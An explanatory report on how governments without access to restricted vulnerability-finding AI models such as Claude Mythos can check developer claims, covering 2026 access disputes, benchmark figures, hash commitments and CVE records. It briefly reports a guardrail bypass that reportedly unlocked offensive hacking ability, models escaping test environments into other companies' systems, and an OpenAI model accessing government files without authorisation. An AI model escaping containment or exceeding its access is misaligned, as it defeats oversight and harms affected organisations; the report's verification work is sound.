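# How governments without access to vulnerability-finding AI models can check what those models do

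## Which governments could test the restricted models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files or taking control of a machine. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits long took rare skill. In 2026, AI companies began to announce models so good at this work that they would not offer them to the general public. A restricted model is one that its developer offers only to selected organisations.

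Governments became involved because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations it chose, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers used them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the core group consisted of 12 US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, received access.

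Most European supervisors could not test Anthropic's claims. Supervisors here are the public bodies that must judge such a model or protect systems from it, including AI regulators, cybersecurity agencies and financial supervisors. The news organisation POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI could not test the model, and its head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given her agency only some insight into how the model worked.

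ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to tell POLITICO whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, had a standing dialogue with the company but did not answer when POLITICO asked whether those talks covered Mythos or whether the office had access to the model. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act on model providers, so giving it access would not give the regulator access. These responses don't show whether either body had access, but the later negotiations over ENISA's access make it very unlikely that the agency had the model in April.

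Britain was the exception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models by voluntary agreement with their developers, published its own assessment of Mythos Preview six days after the announcement. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), from late May, describes AISI as the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The Decoder attributed the difference to technical capacity. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, could pay above the usual public rates and had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in all, but was still struggling to hire in autumn 2025. That explanation fits April well enough, but it does not easily explain why AISI, with the same staff, did not get a new version of the model in September.

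### Four reasons for wanting access

Public bodies want these models for at least four reasons: to verify what a model can do, to check that its safeguards hold, to repair their own systems, and to prepare the firms they supervise. Access that serves one purpose may not help much with another, because each requires a different version of the model, different permissions and a different kind of result.

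To verify a model's capability, a tester has to see it at its best. Safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, interfere with this because a refusal hides what the model could have done. The tester also needs room for elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, a computing budget and repeated attempts to bring out the model's full ability. Testing through an ordinary account, with a spending limit and the filters switched on, will understate that ability, perhaps by a lot, and the tester may not be able to tell by how much.

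To verify safeguards, by contrast, a tester needs the product exactly as customers will receive it, with every filter running, and permission to try to get around the filters. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that Anthropic's June 2026 releases, the general-purpose Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, share an underlying model, and that Fable 5 has additional restrictions against dangerous uses, including offensive hacking. An agency with access only to Mythos 5 can measure the underlying model's ability but can't tell whether Fable 5's restrictions would stop a determined user. If it has only Fable 5, it can test those restrictions, but whenever they work it learns only a lower bound on the underlying ability.

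A ministry that wants to repair its own software needs permission to run the model on its code for weeks or months, and people to sort the results and fix the real vulnerabilities. Britain has tried this in two government pilots. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, an account of a speech on 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credits frontier AI with helping to identify and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in those pilots. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* gives the figure more cautiously, as more than 1,000 *potential* vulnerabilities. Narayan also said that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight, though better administration may have contributed as much to that gain as any model.

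Such a pilot is useful to the ministry, but it verifies little about a developer's claim, because the number of flaws found in one government's systems depends on how insecure those systems already were. Measuring the model's ability would also require knowing how many of the reports were false alarms, how much computing and staff time the pilot used, and what an older tool would have found in the same code.

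A body that wants to prepare firms may not need access to the model if it promptly receives findings that it trusts and is allowed to share. On 15 April, two days after AISI published its findings, ministers sent the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), telling business leaders that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier models. The signatories didn't need to test the model themselves because one competent tester inside the government was enough for all of them. Conversely, an agency may have access to the model on terms that forbid it to publish what it finds, in which case its access doesn't help the banks and hospitals that look to it for advice.

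The verification gap is the difference between what a supervisor must know about a model and what it can check for itself. Its size depends on the purpose. In April the BSI could check nothing about Mythos directly, so its gap on capability was nearly total. AISI's gap was much smaller, but even after testing, the institute could not say for certain whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended systems. A gap that has narrowed can widen again through no fault of the supervisor when a developer releases a new version or another government cuts off access to the old one, and both happened within five months.

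### From the first tests to the June shutdown

AISI's April result quickly led other governments to approach it. In ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report of 29 April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners and said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. She promised that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the next meeting of the AI security institutes, in July. She was offering methods and lessons, so a country that accepted would know better how to test Mythos but would still lack access to it.

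Being American did not guarantee access either. According to press reports that spring, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend the federal government's civilian networks, lacked the model as well. CISA is a different body from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre in the Department of Commerce that tests advanced models. Capacity, a trade publication, describes CAISI as working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to test their models before release. It also reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned three months after his appointment. By The Star's figures CAISI was to receive about 10 million dollars in 2026, against 360 million pounds of government money behind AISI. (The Decoder puts AISI's public funding at 100 million pounds, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though hardly its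 direction.)

The European Union's position began to change in May, when OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own model for security work. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* identifies that model as an advance version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, for testing by EU entities. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, published on 1 June 2026, reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had told the Commission the previous weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then confirmed the agreement on the record.

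On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding 150 organisations in about 15 countries to Project Glasswing. This made the programme a clear example of staged access, in which groups of users receive a model one after another or with different safeguards. Anthropic did not publish the full list, but some newcomers identified themselves, including the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), NATO and the companies Samsung, Okta and SK Telecom. By then Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the participants' systems.

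At the start of June, ENISA seemed likely to be testing Mythos Preview within weeks. It waited more than three months, and then got access to a different model. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access. Counts of which governments "have" a model should therefore separate offers from working access.

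Part of the delay came from the US government. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the second week of June. On 16 June, a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received both models before their release, and that very few others had (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce wrote to Anthropic and required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

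Mondaq, citing public reporting, traces the order to a US company that had warned senior officials about a way around the models' guardrails. The bypass reportedly unlocked the models' full hacking ability, including the discovery of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker. If that account is right, the dispute that interrupted everyone's access was about safeguards, and a foreign agency that had spent April and May testing how well Mythos Preview found flaws would have had nothing to contribute to it.

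Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100 companies and institutions, citing a single unnamed source. On the same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and would begin with a small group of vetted partners. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos "remained in limbo", according to Bloomberg.

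British researchers told Parliament in July that the June episode had exposed how fast decisions made abroad can change what is available in Britain, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Robert Trager, who directs the school's AI governance initiative, called AI a "core national capability". For about two months afterwards, one could fairly have replied that the institute itself had done well out of its arrangements with the American companies.

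### Mythos 5.1 and the American request to go first

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as a model with relaxed safeguards, reserved for organisations in Project Glasswing. The *Financial Times* reported that the UK's AISI did not receive the model before release and that comparable US organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises the report as saying that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

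Anthropic gave no reason. The *Financial Times* reported that unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The June licensing rule is another possible but incomplete explanation, since Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to an EU agency only nine days later.

The story has a named source as well as anonymous briefing, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about the matter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter of 7 September, objected that the institute had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, but did not mention Mythos 5.1. De Zoete raised the model in his own letter, which the press quoted later that month. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had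 made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access". He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's loss of access therefore concerned one model from one developer, and every other foreign body was in the same position.

The Commission's statement of 10 September agrees with this. Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, and that it would not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5 by the time ENISA could use it. The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reports that the tests were meant to evaluate security defences as well as the model's cyber capabilities. ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra at the same time, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).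 The five months in that title run from the first announcement in April.

How much that matters depends on how far Mythos 5.1 differs from Mythos 5, which supervisors outside the United States could not measure. ENISA's results will mostly carry over if the new version is a small improvement, but if it is a large one, they show only the minimum the new version can do. An agency in this position can report what it found in Mythos 5, with the version and date, but should be wary of general claims about what Mythos can do.

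Later in September the issue widened from one model to all new ones, when POLITICO reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US authorities had tested them. POLITICO cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both anonymous, who said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard. The request became public the same week that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government played down the effect and said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

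Bloomberg summarized the American reason as wanting to make sure that American models were secure before anyone shared them with partners, including Britain. The senior official whom POLITICO quoted was blunter, saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy" with every new frontier model.

A model that can write exploits is dangerous to share, so a government might reasonably want to check its security before exporting it, even to a close ally. But AISI receives models precisely to find out whether they are dangerous, and it had handled Mythos Preview in April without any public sign of trouble. Adding a second competent tester also makes it more likely that problems the first one missed are caught. In his remark about American companies, the official asserted a right to go first and did not mention security. His claim that this had always been the policy is hard to check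 from outside, because AISI received Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release but could have received each of them after an American review.

A rule about who goes first only delays the second tester, but the delay may remove the whole value of the test. Developers test in the last weeks before a launch, so an institute that has to wait for another government may receive the model too late to influence its safeguards, or after the launch, when customers and attackers have it too. A delay of a few weeks can amount to a refusal if the institute wants to verify safeguards before release, though it is only a nuisance if the aim is to repair government systems.

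### October to December 2026

The request did not last long, at least in that form. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a *Telegraph* report of 11 October that the administration had withdrawn it and that developers could again give AISI early access. Narayan confirmed the outcome in his speech the next day, saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the laboratories to "retain access" for the institute before release, and that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

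Narayan's word "retain" suggests that no access was ever lost, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. He did not list all the models under evaluation, so the announcement does not settle whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1. When reporters pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models.

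The European bodies kept working with the models available to them. In mid-October an ENISA spokesperson said that the agency was testing models from the French company Mistral for their ability to find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). No American ministry can cut off ENISA's access to a European company's models, which is probably part of their appeal. A stand-in model is one that a supervisor can use and tests in place of one it cannot use. Tests of Mistral's models as stand-ins support only limited conclusions about Mythos.

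By November, ENISA's testing had not yet informed its official threat assessment. The agency kept the EU's cyber threat level at "substantial" for the two years to July 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) points out that this rating does not yet count AI, whose effect ENISA was still evaluating. The same assessment reports that 45 per cent of the IT service management providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. ENISA did not need Mythos to learn this, and providers that slow would be exposed even if Anthropic had greatly overstated the model's ability.

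The AI Office, meanwhile, was still relying on questionnaires. It had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic which outside experts they used to test their models. On 6 November it sent them a second set of questions, about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents to the office, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The office was thus collecting descriptions of other people's tests, while a sister agency with no power to enforce the AI Act on model providers had access to Mythos 5 and could run its own tests.

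At the end of November the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, called for greater cooperation between countries to test new models, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he was opening up AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries. The announcement, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, also promised that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It did not explain whether other governments would see AISI's unpublished results, send their own staff or only receive advice. These options differ greatly because AISI holds the models by agreement with the developers and cannot share them freely.

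### Countries outside Europe and the United States

There is little public evidence about the rest of the world. According to The Star, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to AISI. If The Star's late-May statement about AISI is accurate, none of them had received Mythos Preview for safety testing by then. The 2 June expansion reached about 15 countries, and South Korea's KISA is the only national agency outside Europe that the press identified among the new participants. KISA has access mainly to find and fix flaws, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. An agency can form a view of the model's ability while doing this work, but that view will have the same weaknesses as the British pilots.

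De Zoete reported Anthropic saying that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release. If so, KISA and the Japanese, Indian, Canadian and Australian institutes were again in the same position as AISI, with no access to the model. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. A government can therefore find these models acting on its own servers without having had any right to test them beforehand.

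The table below lists the access that officials or the press have made public. A body missing from it may still have had access, because developers seldom publish full lists and governments also disclose little. When asked in January which companies had given AISI their newest models before release, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models under test (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

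| Body | Model and version | Date (2026) | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Mythos Preview | April | Verify capability | Minister and published results, via The Decoder |
| AISI | Mythos (version not stated) and Fable 5 | Before release | Identify risks in advance | Minister in the Lords, Hansard |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Before public release | Pre-release testing | Director's letter, via ITPro |
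| AISI | Mythos 5.1 | No access at release, 1 September | None | Director's letter, via ITPro |
| AISI | Gemini 4 Argon | October | Verify capability and safeguards | Minister, via The Indian Express |
| CAISI (US) | Unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Ongoing in 2026 | Pre-release testing | Capacity |
| BSI (Germany) | Mythos Preview: talks only | April | None | Head of agency, via The Decoder |
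| ENISA (EU) | Mythos Preview: offer | Late May to 2 June | Testing | Commission, via CPO Magazine |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, without 5.1 | Confirmed 10 September | Evaluate cyber capabilities and defences | Commission, via Business Standard |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | September | Testing | BDM |
| ENISA | Mistral models | October | Test ability to find, fix and exploit flaws | Agency spokesperson, via ECO |
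| AI Office (EU) | No confirmed access | April to November | Supervision by written questions | Commissioner, via ECO |
| KISA (South Korea) | Mythos Preview | Joined in June | Repair, through Project Glasswing | Agency's own confirmation, via CPO Magazine |

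## Stating the claim and reading the developer's evidence

Most of the agencies in that table had to begin with what Anthropic wrote about its own model. In its April announcement, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had identified "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major web browser. A supervisor can't test that claim as written because it omits the number of attempts, who judged the flaws critical, and whether anyone could use them to attack a computer. To check it, a supervisor first has to split it into narrower claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

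### Breaking the claim into parts

The announcement does not distinguish between four abilities that differ considerably in difficulty and danger. A model finds a flaw when it points to a piece of code and reports what is wrong with it, though the report can be mistaken. It proves the flaw when it supplies a proof of concept, a test case that makes the program misbehave. It builds an exploit when it uses the misbehaviour to do something an attacker wants, such as running commands on the machine. It completes a multi-step attack when it combines exploits, reused passwords and configuration errors to reach a goal inside a network.

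Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that someone can trigger a bug, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. ExploitBench, an academic benchmark on which they tested Mythos Preview, divides exploit development alone into 16 separately checked capabilities. The gap between triggering a bug and doing harm is wide in browsers, for example. A browser runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few permissions, so an attacker usually has to link several flaws to take over the computer.

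A figure for any of these abilities also depends on the test conditions, including the model version and the safeguards in place. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company used the final version of Mythos Preview for most of its own tests, while the outside testers of its hacking ability used an early version. Anthropic's filters monitored Mythos Preview for misuse but blocked nothing, so these tests measured the model's capability rather than its safeguards.

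Governments should assess human help, cost and false reports together, because a developer can improve one by making another worse. An expert who steers the model saves computing time but adds human help, and a model that reports everything suspicious will catch more real flaws but also make more false reports. Severity ratings depend on the rater and the scale. A claim of progress needs a comparison with a named older model that worked under the same conditions.

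### What Anthropic measured in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post by Anthropic's own security researchers published together with the system card, describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, hypothesized a flaw, ran the program to test for it, and then reported either a flaw with a proof of concept or that it had found none. The researchers ran many copies, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most promising. A final copy then discarded reports that were correct but unimportant.

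The developer's researchers write that the model found almost all the flaws without human intervention after the first prompt. This claim is specific, but it covers only the discovery of flaws. In two browser cases, the researchers worked with the model to make an exploit more serious.

The researchers are also fairly open about cost. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under 20,000 dollars and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost under 50 dollars, but the researchers warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. A supervisor should use the total, which works out to a few hundred dollars per finding and excludes the cost of the people who checked the reports.

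To compare models, Anthropic ran each one once at each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input, across roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from one to five. Two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each reached the third tier once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers and reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that this is "not exactly thousands of devastating exploits". That is correct, although the article mistakes the entry points for 7,000 separate pieces of software. Still, unlike the announcement, the test gives the number of attempts and a comparison with older models.

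The system card's clearest figure for proving flaws comes from CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a short description. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Some of these flaws may have been described in a model's training data. Anthropic's researchers gave that as a reason for moving on to flaws that nobody had reported.

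The best-known exploit figure needs more careful reading. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. They don't give the number of attempts Mythos Preview made, which the system card lists as 250, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. Opus 4.6 had discovered those crashes earlier, so the test did not measure whether Mythos Preview could find flaws. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox and other outer defences. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws.

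The last point drew the sharpest criticism. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, notes from the card's charts that the rate of full success fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent when Anthropic removed those two flaws, and treats the drop as refuting the finding. That goes too far, because choosing the most useful flaw was part of the task, and an attacker needs only one that works. Still, 72 per cent is a share of trials, and a hurried reader could mistake it for a share of flaws. Anthropic itself reports that the model used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one.

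Anthropic relied on outside testers, whom it did not name in the card, for its evidence on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. The test networks had weak security and no active defenders, and the model failed on another network that imitated industrial control systems.

Anthropic gave much less evidence for the claim about "every major operating system and every major web browser." It did not list all the systems or say how many runs it did on each.

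The claim of "thousands" was extrapolated from a sample. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. From this, Carlini and colleagues projected over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity, though they acknowledged that they could not be certain. Agreement on severity does not measure the false-alarm rate, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objected that outsiders could not tell how often Mythos had flagged sound code.

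The false-alarm rate probably depends on the kind of flaw. A standard tool can confirm memory errors automatically, and Anthropic's researchers encountered no false reports in their searches of the video library FFmpeg. They had no equally reliable test for errors of logic, such as a login check that a user can skip. A single false-alarm rate for both kinds would hide this difference.

### Who counted the ten thousand findings

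Six weeks later, Anthropic answered part of the objection in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May that put the number of high- or critical-severity findings above ten thousand. This total is the weakest figure in the update, which credits it to Anthropic and about 50 partners in one place and to the partners alone in another. The partners were examining their own software, and Anthropic did not list their counts, the severity scales they used or the share of findings that anyone else had checked. It did report that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare's team considered the rate of false reports better than that of human testers, but the update doesn't give the rate.

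The open-source figures are much better. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6 per cent) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4 per cent). About one in ten of the assessed reports was therefore a false alarm, and more than a quarter described real flaws that the model had rated too severely.

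The result was worse than the 89 per cent agreement in April had suggested. Anthropic did not explain the difference, but the two samples may have contained different kinds of report. At the later rate, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws from the open-source reports it already had. The claim of "thousands" therefore holds if the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones. They may not, because Anthropic says it sends the most severe reports for review.

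A fix by the software's maker is stronger evidence, since engineers who know the code have to understand a fault before they can fix it. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that the model's advantage was speed and volume.

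Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) later reported that 180 of the 271 flaws were rated high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary browsing could trigger a flaw rated high, while a moderate one would require the victim to take unusual and complex steps. Mozilla's engineers base the high rating on the type of crash and generally don't build exploits to test it. The 271 fixes are good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but they don't show how many an attacker could have used.

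They also don't measure how much better Mythos Preview is than its predecessor. Anthropic compares the 271 flaws with the 22 that Opus 4.6 found for Firefox 148, and reports a more than tenfold increase. Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better techniques for using them. After the first batch of reports in February, its engineers built a system that runs many copies of a model in parallel to find and test suspected flaws. They also built a wider process around it that removes duplicates. The system had already found an impressive number of unknown flaws with Opus 4.6. Separating the effect of the model from that of the techniques would require running both models through the same system on the same code, and Mozilla's account doesn't include that comparison.

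The 271 flaws do not each have their own CVE record (an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed flaws) because Mozilla groups the flaws that its own team discovers. Three records for Firefox 150 cover 316 flaws found by several methods. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases, including 41 that outsiders had reported.

Anthropic maintains a public dashboard for the open-source scans. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2 per cent of those valid. That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because *About this dashboard* defines valid findings to include flaws that were already known or that maintainers don't intend to fix, and because the firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without outside review, and as far as Anthropic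 knew had patched 629 flaws. Anthropic calls patches the more reliable measure, though a slow one. Because the dashboard combines results from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, readers can't use it to settle a claim about any single model.

| Figure | Ability | Who counted | Who checked | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 high or critical findings | Finding | Glasswing partners, possibly with Anthropic | Not stated for the total | Not given |
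| 1,094 confirmed high or critical open-source flaws | Finding | Anthropic | Six outside firms, a few by Anthropic | 1,752 assessed |
| 271 fixes in Firefox 150 | Finding and proving | Mozilla | Mozilla's engineers | Number of runs not given |
| 629 patched open-source flaws, all Claude models | Finding | Anthropic | Maintainers who fixed them | 5,087 reported |
| 181 working exploits for Firefox 147 | Building an exploit | Anthropic | No outside checker named | 250 trials |

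### Hashes of withheld reports

Anthropic also wanted credit for flaws that it could not yet describe. It used cryptographic commitments, which rely on a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document or produce two documents that share a string. The procedure has four steps:

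1. The developer writes a report on the flaw, computes its hash and publishes only the hash.
2. It sends the report privately to the software's maintainers, who prepare a fix.
3. After the fix, it publishes the report.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published report and compare it with the earlier one.

Carlini and colleagues took the first step in April. Their post lists 15 hashes, computed with the standard function SHA-3-224, for reports and exploits concerning browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and other software. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. One flaw became public on the morning of the post, so the deadline for that report was 20 August at the latest. Anthropic does not appear to have replaced any of the 15. Outsiders can't tell how many are overdue because the post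 doesn't give the dates when Anthropic informed the maintainers.

The dashboard includes a larger ledger with 7,349 entries. When the waiting period for a flaw ends, Anthropic publishes a file listing the project, the flaw's location, when it was found, its severity ratings, a description and the steps to reproduce it. A supervisor can download the file and check its hash without access to the model.

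A match proves that the report existed in its current form when the hash became public. The hash may have become public after the date in the ledger, because Anthropic takes those dates from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than when the hash was computed. A supervisor that wants to rely on the dates should regularly save its own copy of the ledger. Saved copies would also reveal any missing entries, although Anthropic says it never removes a hash and instead marks entries as withdrawn.

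A hash proves very little before the report is published. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the hidden files could be empty. Even a matching hash does not show that the model found the flaw unaided, or how many attempts failed first. Anthropic's description of the hashed file mentions no field for the model version, the number of runs or the amount of human help. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it omits candidates that Anthropic rejected.

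### Selective reporting and commercial interest

A developer chooses which results to publish, so it can mislead readers without writing anything false. Carlini and colleagues describe one such choice openly. They gave the model 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. The researchers then wrote up the two exploits they thought best showed its abilities. Without the other numbers, a reader might have thought those two were typical.

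Anthropic also sells the ability it describes. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it announced on 21 August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, its product for scanning code. A reputation for unmatched skill at finding flaws helps sell that product. This commercial interest is a reason to look for missing figures, though it doesn't make the published ones wrong. Anthropic did disclose several results that a pure sales document would have omitted, including the dependence on two Firefox flaws and several thousand scans of the Linux kernel that led to no working remote exploit.

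The usual reply to the charge of secrecy is that nobody should publish details of flaws that attackers could still use. In April, more than 99 per cent of Anthropic's findings were unpatched. The industry's convention is to wait 90 days after discovery before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. Schneier on Security complained of "a highlight reel" but described the withholding as the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers have long urged. The blog's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called Mozilla's count extraordinary.

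The reply is sound for the description of a flaw and for exploit code. It doesn't apply to the number of runs, the share of false reports or the tests the model failed, because this information would be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's May update supports this, since it gave a rate of false reports for software whose flaws were mostly still secret.

### Questions for the developer

A supervisor can ask for written answers to these questions without having the model:

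- Does each figure count suspected flaws, proven flaws, working exploits or completed attacks?
- Which version of the model produced it, and which safeguards were on?
- How many runs did you make, what did they cost in total, and how many found nothing?
- What did people do between the first prompt and the final report?
- Who rated the severity, on what scale, and how did you choose the reports for review?
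- How many of the reviewed reports were false, for each kind of flaw?
- What did your previous model find in the same code with the same tools and budget?
- Which software makers have confirmed the flaws, and may we speak to them?
- When will you reveal the reports behind your hashes, and will future hashed files record the model version and the number of runs?

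## Checking the public record of software flaws

A supervisor can look for the model's effects in records that the developer doesn't control. If Mythos Preview finds as many real flaws as Anthropic claims, the companies that used it on their own products should have published more flaws than before, and more than companies that could not use it. Most software makers publish the flaws they fix in one international catalogue, so an analyst can test this without access to the model or anyone's permission.

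### Where to look

The CVE List is a public catalogue of software flaws. Each record names the affected product and the organisation that issued the identifier, and gives the dates when the issuer reserved the identifier and when the record was published. Issuers usually reserve an identifier when they accept a report or confirm the flaw. The maker therefore knew of the flaw before the public did, by at least the time between those two dates.

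Software makers also publish advisories with their patches. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) counted 418 flaws in that month's release, of which 62 were critical and one was already being exploited. A total like this quickly shows that a company is fixing many flaws, but it doesn't show why.

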